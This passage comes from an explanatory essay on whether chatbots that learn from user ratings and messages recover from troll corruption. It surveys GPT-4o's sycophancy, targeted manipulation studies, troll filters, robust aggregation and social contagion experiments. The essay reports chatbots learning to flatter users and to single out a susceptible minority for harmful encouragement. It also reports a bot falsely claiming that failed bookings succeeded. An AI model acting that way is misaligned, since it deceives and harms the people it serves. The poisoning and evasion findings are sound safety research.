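A modest change in how the signals are weighted can have a large effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but 60% of users prefer the flattering one, which gives it an advantage of 0.41 on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal counts for half, the candid reply still leads by 0.1, and a bot that starts out equally likely to give either reply and is trained with β = 0.1 will flatter people 27% of the time. If the thumbs signal counts in full and users' preferences stay the same, the flattering reply leads by 0.1 and the bot gives it 74% of the time.

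Users who honestly give a thumbs up to compliments can, in large numbers, teach a chatbot to flatter without intending to. OpenAI's explanation therefore doesn't require trolls, and OpenAI doesn't mention them. Before the release, OpenAI had also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable numbers.

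The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. More ratings would probably not have helped, because later users would have liked agreeable answers for the same reasons as earlier ones.

The ratings also didn't make GPT-4o resemble its users, since people who enjoy compliments don't necessarily give them. The ratings plausibly contributed to the change, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how much weight they had in training or report a version trained without them, and it says that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

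### Learning to single out a susceptible minority

The GPT-4o update changed how the model treated people in general. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on ratings can also produce a bot that treats most people well and a few very badly.

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies as good or bad. They then trained it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the whole process several times.

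In one setting, simulated users told the bot about temptations such as drug use or theft. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them to give in, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

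The good ratings from the other 98% did not dilute this behaviour, because the model could tell those conversations apart from the rest and had to treat the two groups differently to maximise its ratings. This resembles the cases in which a model trained on insecure code misbehaved only when a prompt looked like code, except that here nobody planted the bad examples on purpose.

Developers could easily overlook such a problem. If a bot encouraged every user in the susceptible 2%, someone who read 50 random conversations would have about a one in three chance of seeing no examples. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users.

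The obvious remedies helped only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Williams and colleagues also had another language model discard harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the harm. But in a setting where the bot's attempts to book a ticket kept failing, the filter changed how the bot misbehaved. It had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, and it learned to talk users out of the trip instead when the filter was added.

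In another setting, users asked about politics in ways that revealed their own opinions, and the bot learned to agree strongly with each user, however extreme their views. A bot like this doesn't move towards the centre as its audience grows, because it can earn a good rating from each user without finding a position that suits them all.

The users in these experiments were all simulated, and the researchers had set them up to give harmful replies good ratings. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real users would give them. Similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, make it less likely that the effect was limited to one small model.

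### Polite thanks for failed work

A chatbot can get worse by learning from its users if they can't tell a success from a failure or are too polite to complain. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small language models that did tasks by day and were trained every night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. Most of the models had 600 million parameters and did 30 simulated online shopping tasks a day. Kongsilp measured progress on a separate set of shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

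When the models learned only from attempts that really had succeeded, their scores rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. This was the ideal case, since a deployed bot rarely gets definite confirmation of whether it has succeeded. In other runs, a second small model classified each attempt as a success or failure based on what the simulated user said afterwards.

Those users behaved more like real people. Some thanked the bot warmly for trying and then left without what they had asked for. One version of the second model often misclassified such thanks as approval. Three of its five shopping bots were trained on one to three of these failures on the first night, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day. They never recovered during the two-week test, when at least 96% of what they learned came from failed attempts. The other two bots reached scores of 55 and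 57.

Here, a few bad lessons at the start mattered far more than their number would suggest. The collapsed bots had mostly stopped buying anything, so they had hardly any successes to learn from. The dilution argument depends on good examples continuing to arrive whatever the bot has learned so far, but for these bots they mostly stopped arriving.

An improved version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five bots scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, while the fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite failure. But the strict check left few examples to learn from. The four successful bots slowly declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although the examples they learned from had stayed mostly free of failures.

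More time did not help the bots that judged their own work either, even when they could also read the user's comments. Over a simulated year, the average score of five such bots peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to its starting level by day 14 and ended at 5.

Across 97 two-week shopping runs, bots with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). The problem was worse in a customer service test where customers couldn't check whether the bot had changed their booking or order. The second model interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but those reactions couldn't reveal whether the bot had succeeded, and 80% of the attempts the model approved were failures for which the customer had thanked the bot.

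Kongsilp wrote the behaviour of the simulated shoppers himself, and the models were tiny by current standards, so the exact rates of collapse are weak evidence about commercial chatbots. "Collapse" also has a narrow meaning here, because a bot in the shopping test learned mainly to complete a purchase rather than to choose better products.

### Voters become harder to please

Even honest and well-informed raters may change their standards and so give worse ratings to a bot that has stayed the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* with votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The study covered 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions had not changed.

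For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024, and it increased in every pair. The share also rose over time among votes from the same internet address, so a change in who voted can't fully explain the increase. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023.

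Chen and colleagues think that people came to expect more as better models appeared. Across the whole site, including the new models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose only from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved a great deal. The researchers estimate that the average model at the end of that period would have scored about 78% against the average model at the start.

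Harder questions could produce the same pattern. Chen and colleagues still found the rise after controlling for the language, length and estimated difficulty of the prompts. But their data didn't include the text of prompts or answers, so they may have missed some changes in what people asked.

Voters' comparisons were much steadier than their judgments of quality. In 2024, the stronger model in a pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that named a winner, even as more people rejected both answers. A thumbs up or down rates a single reply, so the standard behind it probably drifts too. If a developer pools several years of these ratings, some older thumbs up may be for answers that today's users would reject, and the bot learns a standard somewhere between the old one and the current one. Asking users to choose between two replies should avoid much of this.

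Developers who want to keep using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could also collect ratings for a few unchanged models, to track how strictly users rate. Chen and colleagues used other models to estimate how users' strictness changed each month. After they subtracted that change, the average rise in "both are bad" votes for a given model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

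## Telling good-faith users from trolls

A chatbot can give some users less influence than others. If its developers can identify the trolls, they can discard those users' messages and ratings without waiting for ordinary users to outnumber them. A program has to infer who the trolls are from what people type or how they vote. In simulations, such programs work well against some kinds of troll. But most of them depend on honest users being in the majority, and they can mistake people with unusual opinions for trolls.

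### How SafetyMix simulates trolls

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes SafetyMix, a test built at Meta. It trains a classifier to sort messages into safe and unsafe, a simpler task than holding a conversation. Simulated users supply both the messages and the labels.

The messages come from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers wrote for an earlier study. A tenth of the pool is unsafe. Half of the pool is ordinary text. For the other half, the crowdworkers tried to write messages that would be hard for a program to classify, such as abuse without swear words. For each run, Ju and colleagues drew 200 training messages and gave each simulated user about ten.

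Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were trolls. Standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. Other runs used different kinds of trolls, including some that marked everything safe. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only subtle abuse and marked all of it safe.

The classifier misjudged 4% of a clean set of test messages when all the users were helpers, and 31% when half were standard trolls. Random guessing would give 50%, because Ju and colleagues weighted safe and unsafe messages equally. An audience that is half trolls is much more hostile than BlenderBot 3's, where 26% of conversations were adversarial.

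### Judging a message by its sender's other messages

Most of the filters that Ju and colleagues tested start with the same procedure, called cross-validation:

1. Split the training messages into several groups.
2. Set one group aside, train a classifier on the others, and use it to predict the labels of the group it hasn't seen.
3. Repeat this until every message has a prediction.
4. Count a disagreement wherever the prediction differs from the user's label.

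A developer can then remove every disputed message, or remove all messages from users with too many disagreements. A combined filter removes all messages from the worst users and only the disputed messages from the rest.

An invented example shows why a user's other messages help. If the predictions are right 80% of the time, they will disagree with 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of a standard troll's. Removing every message with a disputed label eliminates 80% of the wrong labels, but also 20% of the correct ones. Removing every user with at least six disputed labels out of ten catches about 81% of the trolls and fewer than 1% of the helpers.

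The predictions in SafetyMix were worse than this, since the classifiers behind them had also learned from wrong labels. These were the final error rates:

| Filter | No trolls | Standard trolls | Trolls who mark everything safe | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Reverse disputed labels | 6% | 23% | 18% | 29% |
| Remove disputed messages | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
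| Blend users' labels with the classifier's own predictions | 4% | 24% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove whole users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Remove both users and messages | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Score each message partly by its sender's others | 4% | 15% | 17% | 30% |
| Remove bad labels with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The combined filter cut the error against standard trolls from 31% to 12%, not far from the 8% possible with perfect knowledge, even though only 54% of the messages it removed were mislabelled. Removing whole users worked less well on its own, partly because it also discarded the correct labels that trolls sometimes gave.

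With only about 20 users in a run, misjudging one affects 5% of the data. A popular chatbot would have far more messages, but many of its users would send too few for a filter to judge them individually.

### Trolls who pass off subtle abuse as safe

Five of the six filters did worse against gaslight trolls than no filter, with error rates of 28% to 38% compared with 21%. The sixth made no difference. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse to learn from. They don't explain why removing whole users gave the worst result, even though it caught 63% of the trolls' messages and removed nobody else's.

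A bot that learns by imitation faces a similar problem, because its users don't label anything and it treats every message as an example of what to say. Tay's trolls often used crude slurs, which are easier to detect than the abuse in this test. But trolls who know about a filter have a reason to write more subtly.

Ju and colleagues also tried two of the methods on 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response, and the majority vote became its label. An existing safety classifier then scored the messages. Taking the scores of a user's other messages into account identified bad messages more accurately than scoring each message alone. This supports judging users as well as messages, but Ju and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the messages left after filtering.

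### Filters that learn along with the bot

Ju and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study whether "errors would compound over iterations, or if the model would be self-correcting". The dilution argument depends on the answer, because Crosbie's forecast is about a bot that trolls have already corrupted and that keeps learning. SafetyMix trains each classifier only once, on a fixed set of messages.

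Later work gives some reason to worry about a corrupted start. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each rater is while they fine-tune a language model on the ratings. Suppose a rater prefers one reply to another. If *p* is the probability that the model currently gives to that preference being right, and *r* is the rater's estimated reliability, the probability that the vote is correct is

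*w* = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

The rater's new reliability is the average of *w* over all their votes. Votes with a high *w* count for more in training, and those with a very low *w* count as evidence for the opposite preference.

If *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.9, *w* is about 0.99, so the rater is trusted more. But if trolls have already corrupted the bot, it might give an honest rater's polite choices a *p* of only 0.1. If nothing else changes, the rater's reliability then drops from 0.9 to 0.5 after one update, 0.1 after two and about 0.01 after three. The bot would then learn the opposite of what its honest users told it. Real training is more gradual, and *p* changes along the way, but Cao and colleagues warn that the method might fail if the starting model is highly misaligned.

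They started with well-behaved models and saw no such failure. With votes from 227 real annotators, the method raised a Llama 3 model's win rate in an automatic comparison from 36.7% to 41.1%. The annotators disagreed with one another, but they weren't trolls trying to corrupt the model.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the starting point directly, using simulated raters and no chatbot. Its method can give a rater negative trust and reverse their votes, so that someone who always votes for the worse option becomes a useful source. With three honest raters and one who always voted for the worse option, the method learned the right preferences in all 200 runs when it started with no preferences, but in only 36% of runs when it started with strong random ones.

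With one honest rater and three adversarial ones, the version that started without preferences failed every time because it treated the adversaries as reliable and reversed the honest rater's votes. In a test with ten raters, it was right about 99% of the time when honest raters outnumbered adversarial ones. Hosseini and colleagues call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

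If the same holds for chatbots, a filter of this kind should be in place before the trolls arrive. A developer who adds one later would do better to restart from a clean copy of the bot than to use the corrupted one to identify trustworthy users.

### Human approval of what Mitsuku learned

Another option is to have people check what a bot will remember. Pandorabots, which runs a chatbot-building platform, did this with the award-winning chatbot Mitsuku. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, explained in Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* that a bot could remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor had to approve anything it would retain for everyone. Kunze said that trolls had organised on 4chan several times to corrupt Mitsuku and had failed.

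This is the company's own account, without figures or independent confirmation. But the system probably faced plenty of abuse. Experience Magazine's *When users get mean these chatbots sass back* (2020) reports that about 30% of users' inputs to Mitsuku contained abuse, swearing or sex talk. When humans must approve what a bot learns, the share of hostile messages matters much less, because trolls can't teach the bot anything the supervisors reject, though they can still waste the supervisors' time.

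The main drawback of human review is the labour. If Microsoft's staff had spent ten seconds checking one message for each of Tay's 96,000 tweets, the work would have filled about 33 eight-hour shifts. Approving a few new facts takes much less work, but the bot then learns little from most of its conversations.

### Averages that resist extreme ratings

Developers can also limit trolls' influence without identifying them, by combining ratings with a trimmed mean or a median. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging, and the median is the middle rating. Suppose 100 people rate an abusive reply from 0 to 100, and the honest users all give it 10 while the trolls all give it 100. The median is 10 if fewer than half the raters are trolls, and the trimmed mean is 10 if the trimming removes all the trolls' ratings.

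| Average | 10 trolls | 30 trolls | 55 trolls | Share of trolls it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19 | 37 | 59.5 | None |
| Mean without the top and bottom 20% | 10 | 25 | 62.5 | Up to 20% |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 100 | Just under 50% |

"Tolerating" trolls here means that they can't push the result outside the range of honest ratings, however extreme their own. They can still move it within that range. If honest users disagree and 40% of raters are trolls who always give 100, the median falls at about the 83rd percentile of the honest ratings.

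The median also depends on whether it is taken over messages or people. In the earlier example, 50 trolls among 1,000 users sent 72% of the messages. If every message carried a rating, the median rating would be a troll's, but counting each person once would make it an ordinary user's. Counting this way requires recognising people who open several accounts.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, almost completely ruin the result of one existing training method. In their example, the rater gains a large influence over the bot by exaggerating a preference about something nobody else cares about. The researchers propose describing each rater's preferences as a list of numbers and taking the median of each number across raters. Under some extra assumptions, this removes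 most of the incentive to lie.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, without such assumptions, any method that never rewards lying can in the worst case achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction among *k* raters. With 100 raters, that limit is 1%.

A median also discards much of what honest people think. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the median is a majority vote, so it gives the same result whether 51% or 99% of users liked a reply.

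### Whose standard decides who is a troll

In SafetyMix, a troll is someone whose labels differ from those in the original data. A deployed filter has no original labels to compare against, so it usually treats agreement with other users, or with a model trained on them, as a sign of honesty. This works best for questions of fact. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used people's judgements of which of two faces was older. Estimating each worker's reliability kept the ranking fairly accurate even when 44.4% of the workers were artificial spammers. Judgements of whether a joke is too rude can't be checked against a record, as judgements of age can.

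On questions of opinion, filters meant to remove spammers often remove people who disagree with the majority instead. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found this in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, when they tested three common filters on two sets of answers in which other checks had already identified the spammers. In one set, 123 people had rated the safety of 350 pieces of text, and in the other, 207 crowdworkers had answered questions about their work. On the crowdworker survey, none of the filters classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer.

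Most real spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, while honest raters' answers varied more. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters, because removing more moved the average answer away from the honest raters' average. These spammers were careless paid workers, and trolls may be easier to spot, but a filter that looks for disagreement would also struggle to tell a troll from a dissenter.

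*The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that majority votes on toxicity and safety silence minority groups, and that the resulting standard is typically Western, white and male. *NUTMEG* (2025) is meant to separate a group's consistent disagreement from spam. In simulations, it recovered most of the minority's true answers but was less accurate for the minority than for the majority. Its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as spam rose from none to 25%.

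*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes trusting people more when their answers are consistent, for example when they don't change with the wording or the order of the options. That would protect dissenters with settled views, but also trolls who reliably vote for abuse.

A developer can instead impose its own standard. Microsoft did this with Zo, the chatbot it released a few months after Tay, by blocking subjects such as Jews, Muslims and the Middle East. When Quartz's reporter wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically, but when she added that it was for being Muslim, Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also rejected a mention of a bar mitzvah but accepted one of church. The blocked subjects were largely those that Tay's trolls had exploited, so the block also shut out ordinary teenagers who belonged to the groups the trolls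 had attacked.

Under any of these standards, the bot learns only from the users or messages that pass the test, which changes what "representative" can mean. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are trolls, and a filter removes 90% of them but also 10% of the other 950 users. It excludes 45 trolls and 95 ordinary users. If those 95 are mostly people with unusual opinions, the bot will become more "centrist", as Crosbie expected, but less representative of the people who talk to it.

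## How early behaviour changes who comes and what they say

All the dilution calculations so far rely on the argument's fourth premise, that a bot's behaviour does not affect the messages it receives. This premise can fail in two ways. A hostile bot may change who writes to it, by attracting trolls or driving ordinary users away, and it may provoke people who would otherwise have been polite. In both cases, hostile messages become a larger share of what the bot receives.

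If this effect is strong enough, the bot never recovers. Experiments with songs, votes and online comments suggest that people follow a bad example, but probably not closely enough for imitation alone to keep a bot hostile. The experiments are less informative about how many trolls a hostile bot would attract, which may matter more.

### A model in which the bad start never fades

The Pólya urn is a simple model of how early events can have lasting effects. Suppose an urn holds six red balls, which represent hostile messages, and four white balls, which represent ordinary ones. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each added ball is a new message to the bot, and the chance that it is hostile equals the hostile share of the messages the bot already has.

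The first draw is red 60% of the time, and then 7 of the 11 balls are red. Otherwise 6 of the 11 are red. The average hostile share after the first draw is therefore

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6.

The same reasoning applies to every later draw, so the expected hostile share stays at 60% forever.

That is an average over many urns. The share at which any single urn settles depends heavily on luck in the first few draws. In about four out of five such urns, the final hostile share is between 40% and 80%, and in one out of four, the hostile balls end up in the minority. Luck matters less when the urn starts with more balls. If it starts with 60,000 hostile balls and 40,000 ordinary ones, its hostile share will almost certainly stay within half a percentage point of 60%. When later input did not depend on the bot's behaviour, a bot with the same start that weighed all messages equally had a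 hostile share of only 8% after thirty days.

Real users would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose half of the new messages match the bot's current mix and the other half are 5% hostile whatever the bot does. The bot still falls toward 5%, but more slowly than it would without imitation. Its distance from 5% shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the total number of messages. Over thirty days that total grows sixteenfold, so the gap shrinks from 55 points to about 14, which leaves the bot 19% hostile.

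People who ignore a bad example can also influence others. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt considers a population in which many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what is best. Their choices give others a reason to choose the better option too, so it becomes more popular and may eventually overtake the others. Similarly, users who stay polite to a rude chatbot would give it something better to copy.

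### A threshold between recovery and lasting hostility

In the urn, the hostility of new messages rises in exact proportion to the bot's own. A real audience might respond less evenly. People may overlook an occasional insult, while a bot that is abusive much of the time becomes famous for it. The following formula has this shape:

f(x) = 0.05 + 0.7x² / (x² + 0.16).

Here x is the hostile share of what the bot says, and f(x) is the hostile share of the messages it then receives and learns to imitate. The numbers are made up for illustration. The 0.05 is the hostile share it receives even if it is never hostile, and the 0.7 sets how much its own behaviour can add. Because 0.16 is 0.4 squared, the bot's behaviour adds half of that 0.7 when 40% of what it says is hostile.

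| Bot's hostile share | Hostile share of new messages | The bot becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% | Slightly more hostile |
| 20% | 19.0% | Less hostile |
| 30% | 30.2% | Slightly more hostile |
| 60% | 53.5% | Less hostile |

The bot stops changing when the new messages are exactly as hostile as it already is, so that f(x) = x. This equation can be rearranged as

(x − 0.4)(x² − 0.35x + 0.02) = 0,

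and its solutions are about 7%, 28% and 40%. From any point below 28% the bot drifts to 7%, and from any point above 28% it drifts to 40%. Someone watching a bot that started at 60% would see it improve for a while and might conclude that dilution was working. The improvement would then stop at 40%, and waiting longer would not help.

The threshold also makes fast forgetting more dangerous. If a bot has settled at 7% and replaces half of its memory every day, one day of raiding, with 60% of the messages hostile, pushes it to about 34%. That is past the threshold, so the bot keeps getting worse after the raid and ends up at 40%. If its behaviour had no effect on its audience, it would be nearly back to normal within a week. A bot that replaces only a tenth of its memory each day reaches 12% after the same raid and recovers.

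The same arithmetic can help a developer. If the fast-forgetting bot is stuck at 40%, a single day of filtered messages, only 5% of them hostile, brings it down to 22.5%, and from there it recovers on its own. The slower bot needs five such days. Just below the threshold, though, recovery without filtering is slow because the new messages are almost as hostile as the bot. The fast-forgetting bot needs about a month to fall from 25% to 10%, compared with two days if its behaviour had no effect on its audience.

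This result depends on how strongly the audience responds. If the strength of that response is 0.6 instead of 0.7, the hostile resting point disappears and the bot always returns to about 7%. Crosbie's expectation that trolls lose interest could therefore be right even for a bot that seems stuck near 40%. If its notoriety attracts slightly fewer trolls each month, the bot may stay there for some time and then begin to recover.

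### Early popularity and early votes

Researchers have tested whether chance early differences last by controlling what people see of each other's choices. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could download songs that were new to them. Only some could see what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best songs rarely did poorly.

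In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the songs' true popularity ranking, so that unpopular songs looked like hits, and showed the false ranking to participants in a market of 12,207 people. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered.

These results fit neither the urn, in which no colour is better than another, nor the belief that quality always wins. If most people prefer a polite chatbot, the recovery of the best songs favours Crosbie. However, an unpopular song stayed on the website, where anyone could still try it and like it. When a bot has almost stopped giving polite replies, its users have little chance to see one and prefer it.

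Early approval may also last longer than early disapproval. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly manipulated the ratings of comments on a news site. According to MIT News, the site resembled Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. A fake positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25%. Other users corrected fake negative ratings. Both kinds of fake rating also led more people to vote.

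If a bot learned from ratings like these, trolls' upvotes on an abusive reply would have a lasting effect, while their downvotes on a polite one would soon stop mattering. But this herding requires raters to see each other's votes. Someone who gives ChatGPT a thumbs up normally can't see how others rated the answer, so it should not happen there. The likes and retweets on Tay's tweets were public, but there is no evidence that Tay learned from them.

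### Ordinary people who copy trolls

What users type to a chatbot is more like a comment in an online discussion than a download or a vote, which is a choice among things that already exist. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested whether hostile comments lead ordinary people to write more of them. They defined trolling broadly to include offensive posts, irrelevant posts and attempts to make others angry.

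The researchers paid 667 people in the United States to take a quiz and then discuss an article that urged women to vote for Hillary Clinton. Some got an easy quiz, while others got a hard one, on which they averaged 1.9 correct answers out of 15, and this left them in a worse mood. The researchers also varied the first three comments under the article, which were harmless or written in the style of trolls. They ran 32 separate discussions, eight for each combination of quiz and comments, to prevent one disruptive person from skewing the results.

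When the quiz was easy and the opening comments were harmless, 35% of participants' posts counted as trolling. A hard quiz or troll comments alone raised this to just under half, and the two together raised it to 68%. Even the lowest figure is far above normal rates, probably because everybody had to post something and off-topic remarks counted, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the levels. Three troll comments made trolling considerably more common, but many people who saw them still wrote decent replies.

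Cheng and colleagues then looked for the same effect in 16.5 million comments on CNN's website. They paired discussions on similar topics, where only one discussion in each pair opened with a comment that readers had flagged as abusive. Readers flagged 3.1% of later comments by other people in those discussions, compared with 1.7% in the matched ones. The effect was smaller but still present in the second half of the discussions, where the rates were 2.1% and 1.3%.

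Another of their comparisons comes close to measuring the curve in the threshold model. In threads of at least five comments, they checked how often readers flagged the fifth when it came from someone new to the thread. The rate rose with each additional flagged comment among the first four, from 2% with none to 7% with one and 49% with all four.

Except in the clean threads, the newcomer's comment was less likely to be hostile than the comments before it. When a quarter of the earlier comments were hostile, the newcomer's was hostile 7% of the time, well below the 25% that an urn model would produce. If people treated a chatbot the same way, the curve would have only one resting point, close to 2%, and the bot would return to it from any starting level of hostility.

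These figures may overstate how much people copy each other, since an infuriating article can provoke the fifth comment as well as the first four. They could also be too low for a chatbot, because a hostile bot insults the person whose next message it will learn from, while a hostile comment on CNN is often aimed at someone other than the next commenter. More importantly, the researchers excluded users the site had banned, because they wanted to study the general population. Their results are therefore about what ordinary people do after reading hostile comments, not how many determined trolls such comments attract.

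People also carried a little of the hostility into other discussions. Among users with no previous flags, 2.2% of those who had taken part in a thread containing someone else's flagged comment had their next comment in a different discussion flagged, compared with 1.7% of similar users who had been in threads without flagged comments. Trolls who publicly provoke a bot on a social platform may therefore affect what bystanders later write to it.

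### What people write when the hostility disappears

A recovering bot exposes its users to less hostility than before. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, created a similar change on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which secretly hid toxic posts and comments from about half of them for six weeks. This reduced the average toxicity of what those users saw in the browser by 73%.

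The extension never hid anything the participants wrote, yet their own posts became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. There was no significant effect on YouTube, where people mainly watch videos. Some of the improvement may have occurred simply because people can't write an angry reply to a post they haven't seen. But a bot that stops insulting people would also remove a reason for angry replies.

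A second experiment found a weaker response. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), a TikTok-like video platform in India replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with randomly chosen posts, while 6 million others kept their usual feeds. Kalra counted a post as toxic if it was political and abusive towards India's Muslim minority. Over a month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer.

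The random feed helped test whether toxic sharing is contagious, because it increased exposure among the users who had previously seen the least toxic material. They went from seeing 10 toxic posts a month to 13, but did not share more of them. Users with a taste for such posts shared a larger proportion of the ones they still saw. Using a model of users' behaviour, Kalra estimated that cutting exposure by 1% reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%, and concluded that people's existing tastes explain most of what they do.

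The two experiments can be roughly compared with the urn, where halving the bot's hostility would halve that of new messages. If the effects scale evenly, halving people's exposure to toxicity would make their own posts about 17% to 21% less toxic, based on the Facebook and Twitter figures, and would reduce toxic sharing by about 8%, based on Kalra's estimate. The real response may be stronger, because the browser extension did not work on phones and so reduced participants' total exposure by less than 73%. Sharing someone else's post also differs from writing one. Even so, both results suggest that users only partly match the tone around them, which would slow dilution without stopping it.

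### Who leaves a calmer place, and who comes to a hostile one

Both experiments also show that some people use a platform less when they see less hostility there. In India, the users who had seen the most toxic posts viewed 23% fewer posts in total, compared with 14% fewer for the average user, and they reported spending more time on other platforms. This is only partly evidence about hostility, because a random feed also removes the music, romance and religion that people had come for.

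The browser experiment is the cleaner test because it hid toxic posts and left the rest of the feed alone. Participants spent 9% less time on Facebook and 22% more time on a set of other sites, mostly social media. Engagement fell most among people whose feeds had been more toxic than average before the experiment. If trolls behave in the same way, a bot that becomes more polite will lose some of them to easier targets. Each departure will make the bot's input a little more polite, which could speed up its recovery.

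The idea that hostility drives ordinary people away has less support. The average participant used Facebook more when the toxic posts were visible, even though the classifier's training material defined a toxic comment as one likely to make people leave a discussion. In a separate survey of 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments underneath. They seemed to do so out of curiosity, which did not always mean they enjoyed the posts. There were signs that people would want more money to read hateful posts than neutral ones in a future task.

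People may even miss the hostility when it is removed. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts from some of 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Those users became lonelier and reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Hiding a similar amount of randomly chosen material had no such effect on mental health. The researchers think that even hostile exchanges make people feel that others are present. But the harm was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where they talk with strangers about shared interests. Visiting a public chatbot is probably more like using Reddit than like quarrelling with friends.

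None of this shows that ordinary users would have stayed with Tay. People can enjoy reading an argument between others without enjoying being called a slur by a chatbot, and members of the groups under attack have more reason to leave than the average participant in these studies. Curious visitors can also harm as well as help a bot that learns from them. Even decent people who have read that a chatbot denies the Holocaust are likely to begin by asking it about the Holocaust.

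In the threshold model, a bot stays stuck at 40% hostility only if its behaviour lowers the ratio of ordinary to hostile messages it receives by a factor of nearly 13. A bot that is never hostile gets 19 ordinary messages for every hostile one, while the stuck bot gets only 1.5. That would happen if, for example, the stuck bot received four times as many hostile messages and slightly less than a third as many ordinary ones.

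Zeng and colleagues found differences this large between the audiences of different bots, but their comparison does not show that any model attracted harassment by being hostile. The claim that a single bot's behaviour caused a thirteenfold change in its own audience is much stronger. Ordinary people copying each other would not be enough to produce such a change. Many trolls would have to arrive, many other users would have to leave, or some of both.

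Whether an influx of trolls to Tay would have lasted depends on what they enjoyed. If they enjoyed corrupting an innocent character, they would have had little reason to stay once the bot was hostile. If they liked having a machine that insulted people in public, they could have kept coming back. The experiments on social media can't separate these motives, because nobody in them was trying to change what a machine would say.

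Developers could adapt the Music Lab approach to a learning chatbot by running several copies of the same bot, giving half of them a hostile start, assigning new users to a copy at random and recording who returns and what they write. This would show how a bot's behaviour changes the people who have already used it. To find out whether a hostile bot also attracts trolls, they would have to give each copy its own public account and let people choose which to visit.

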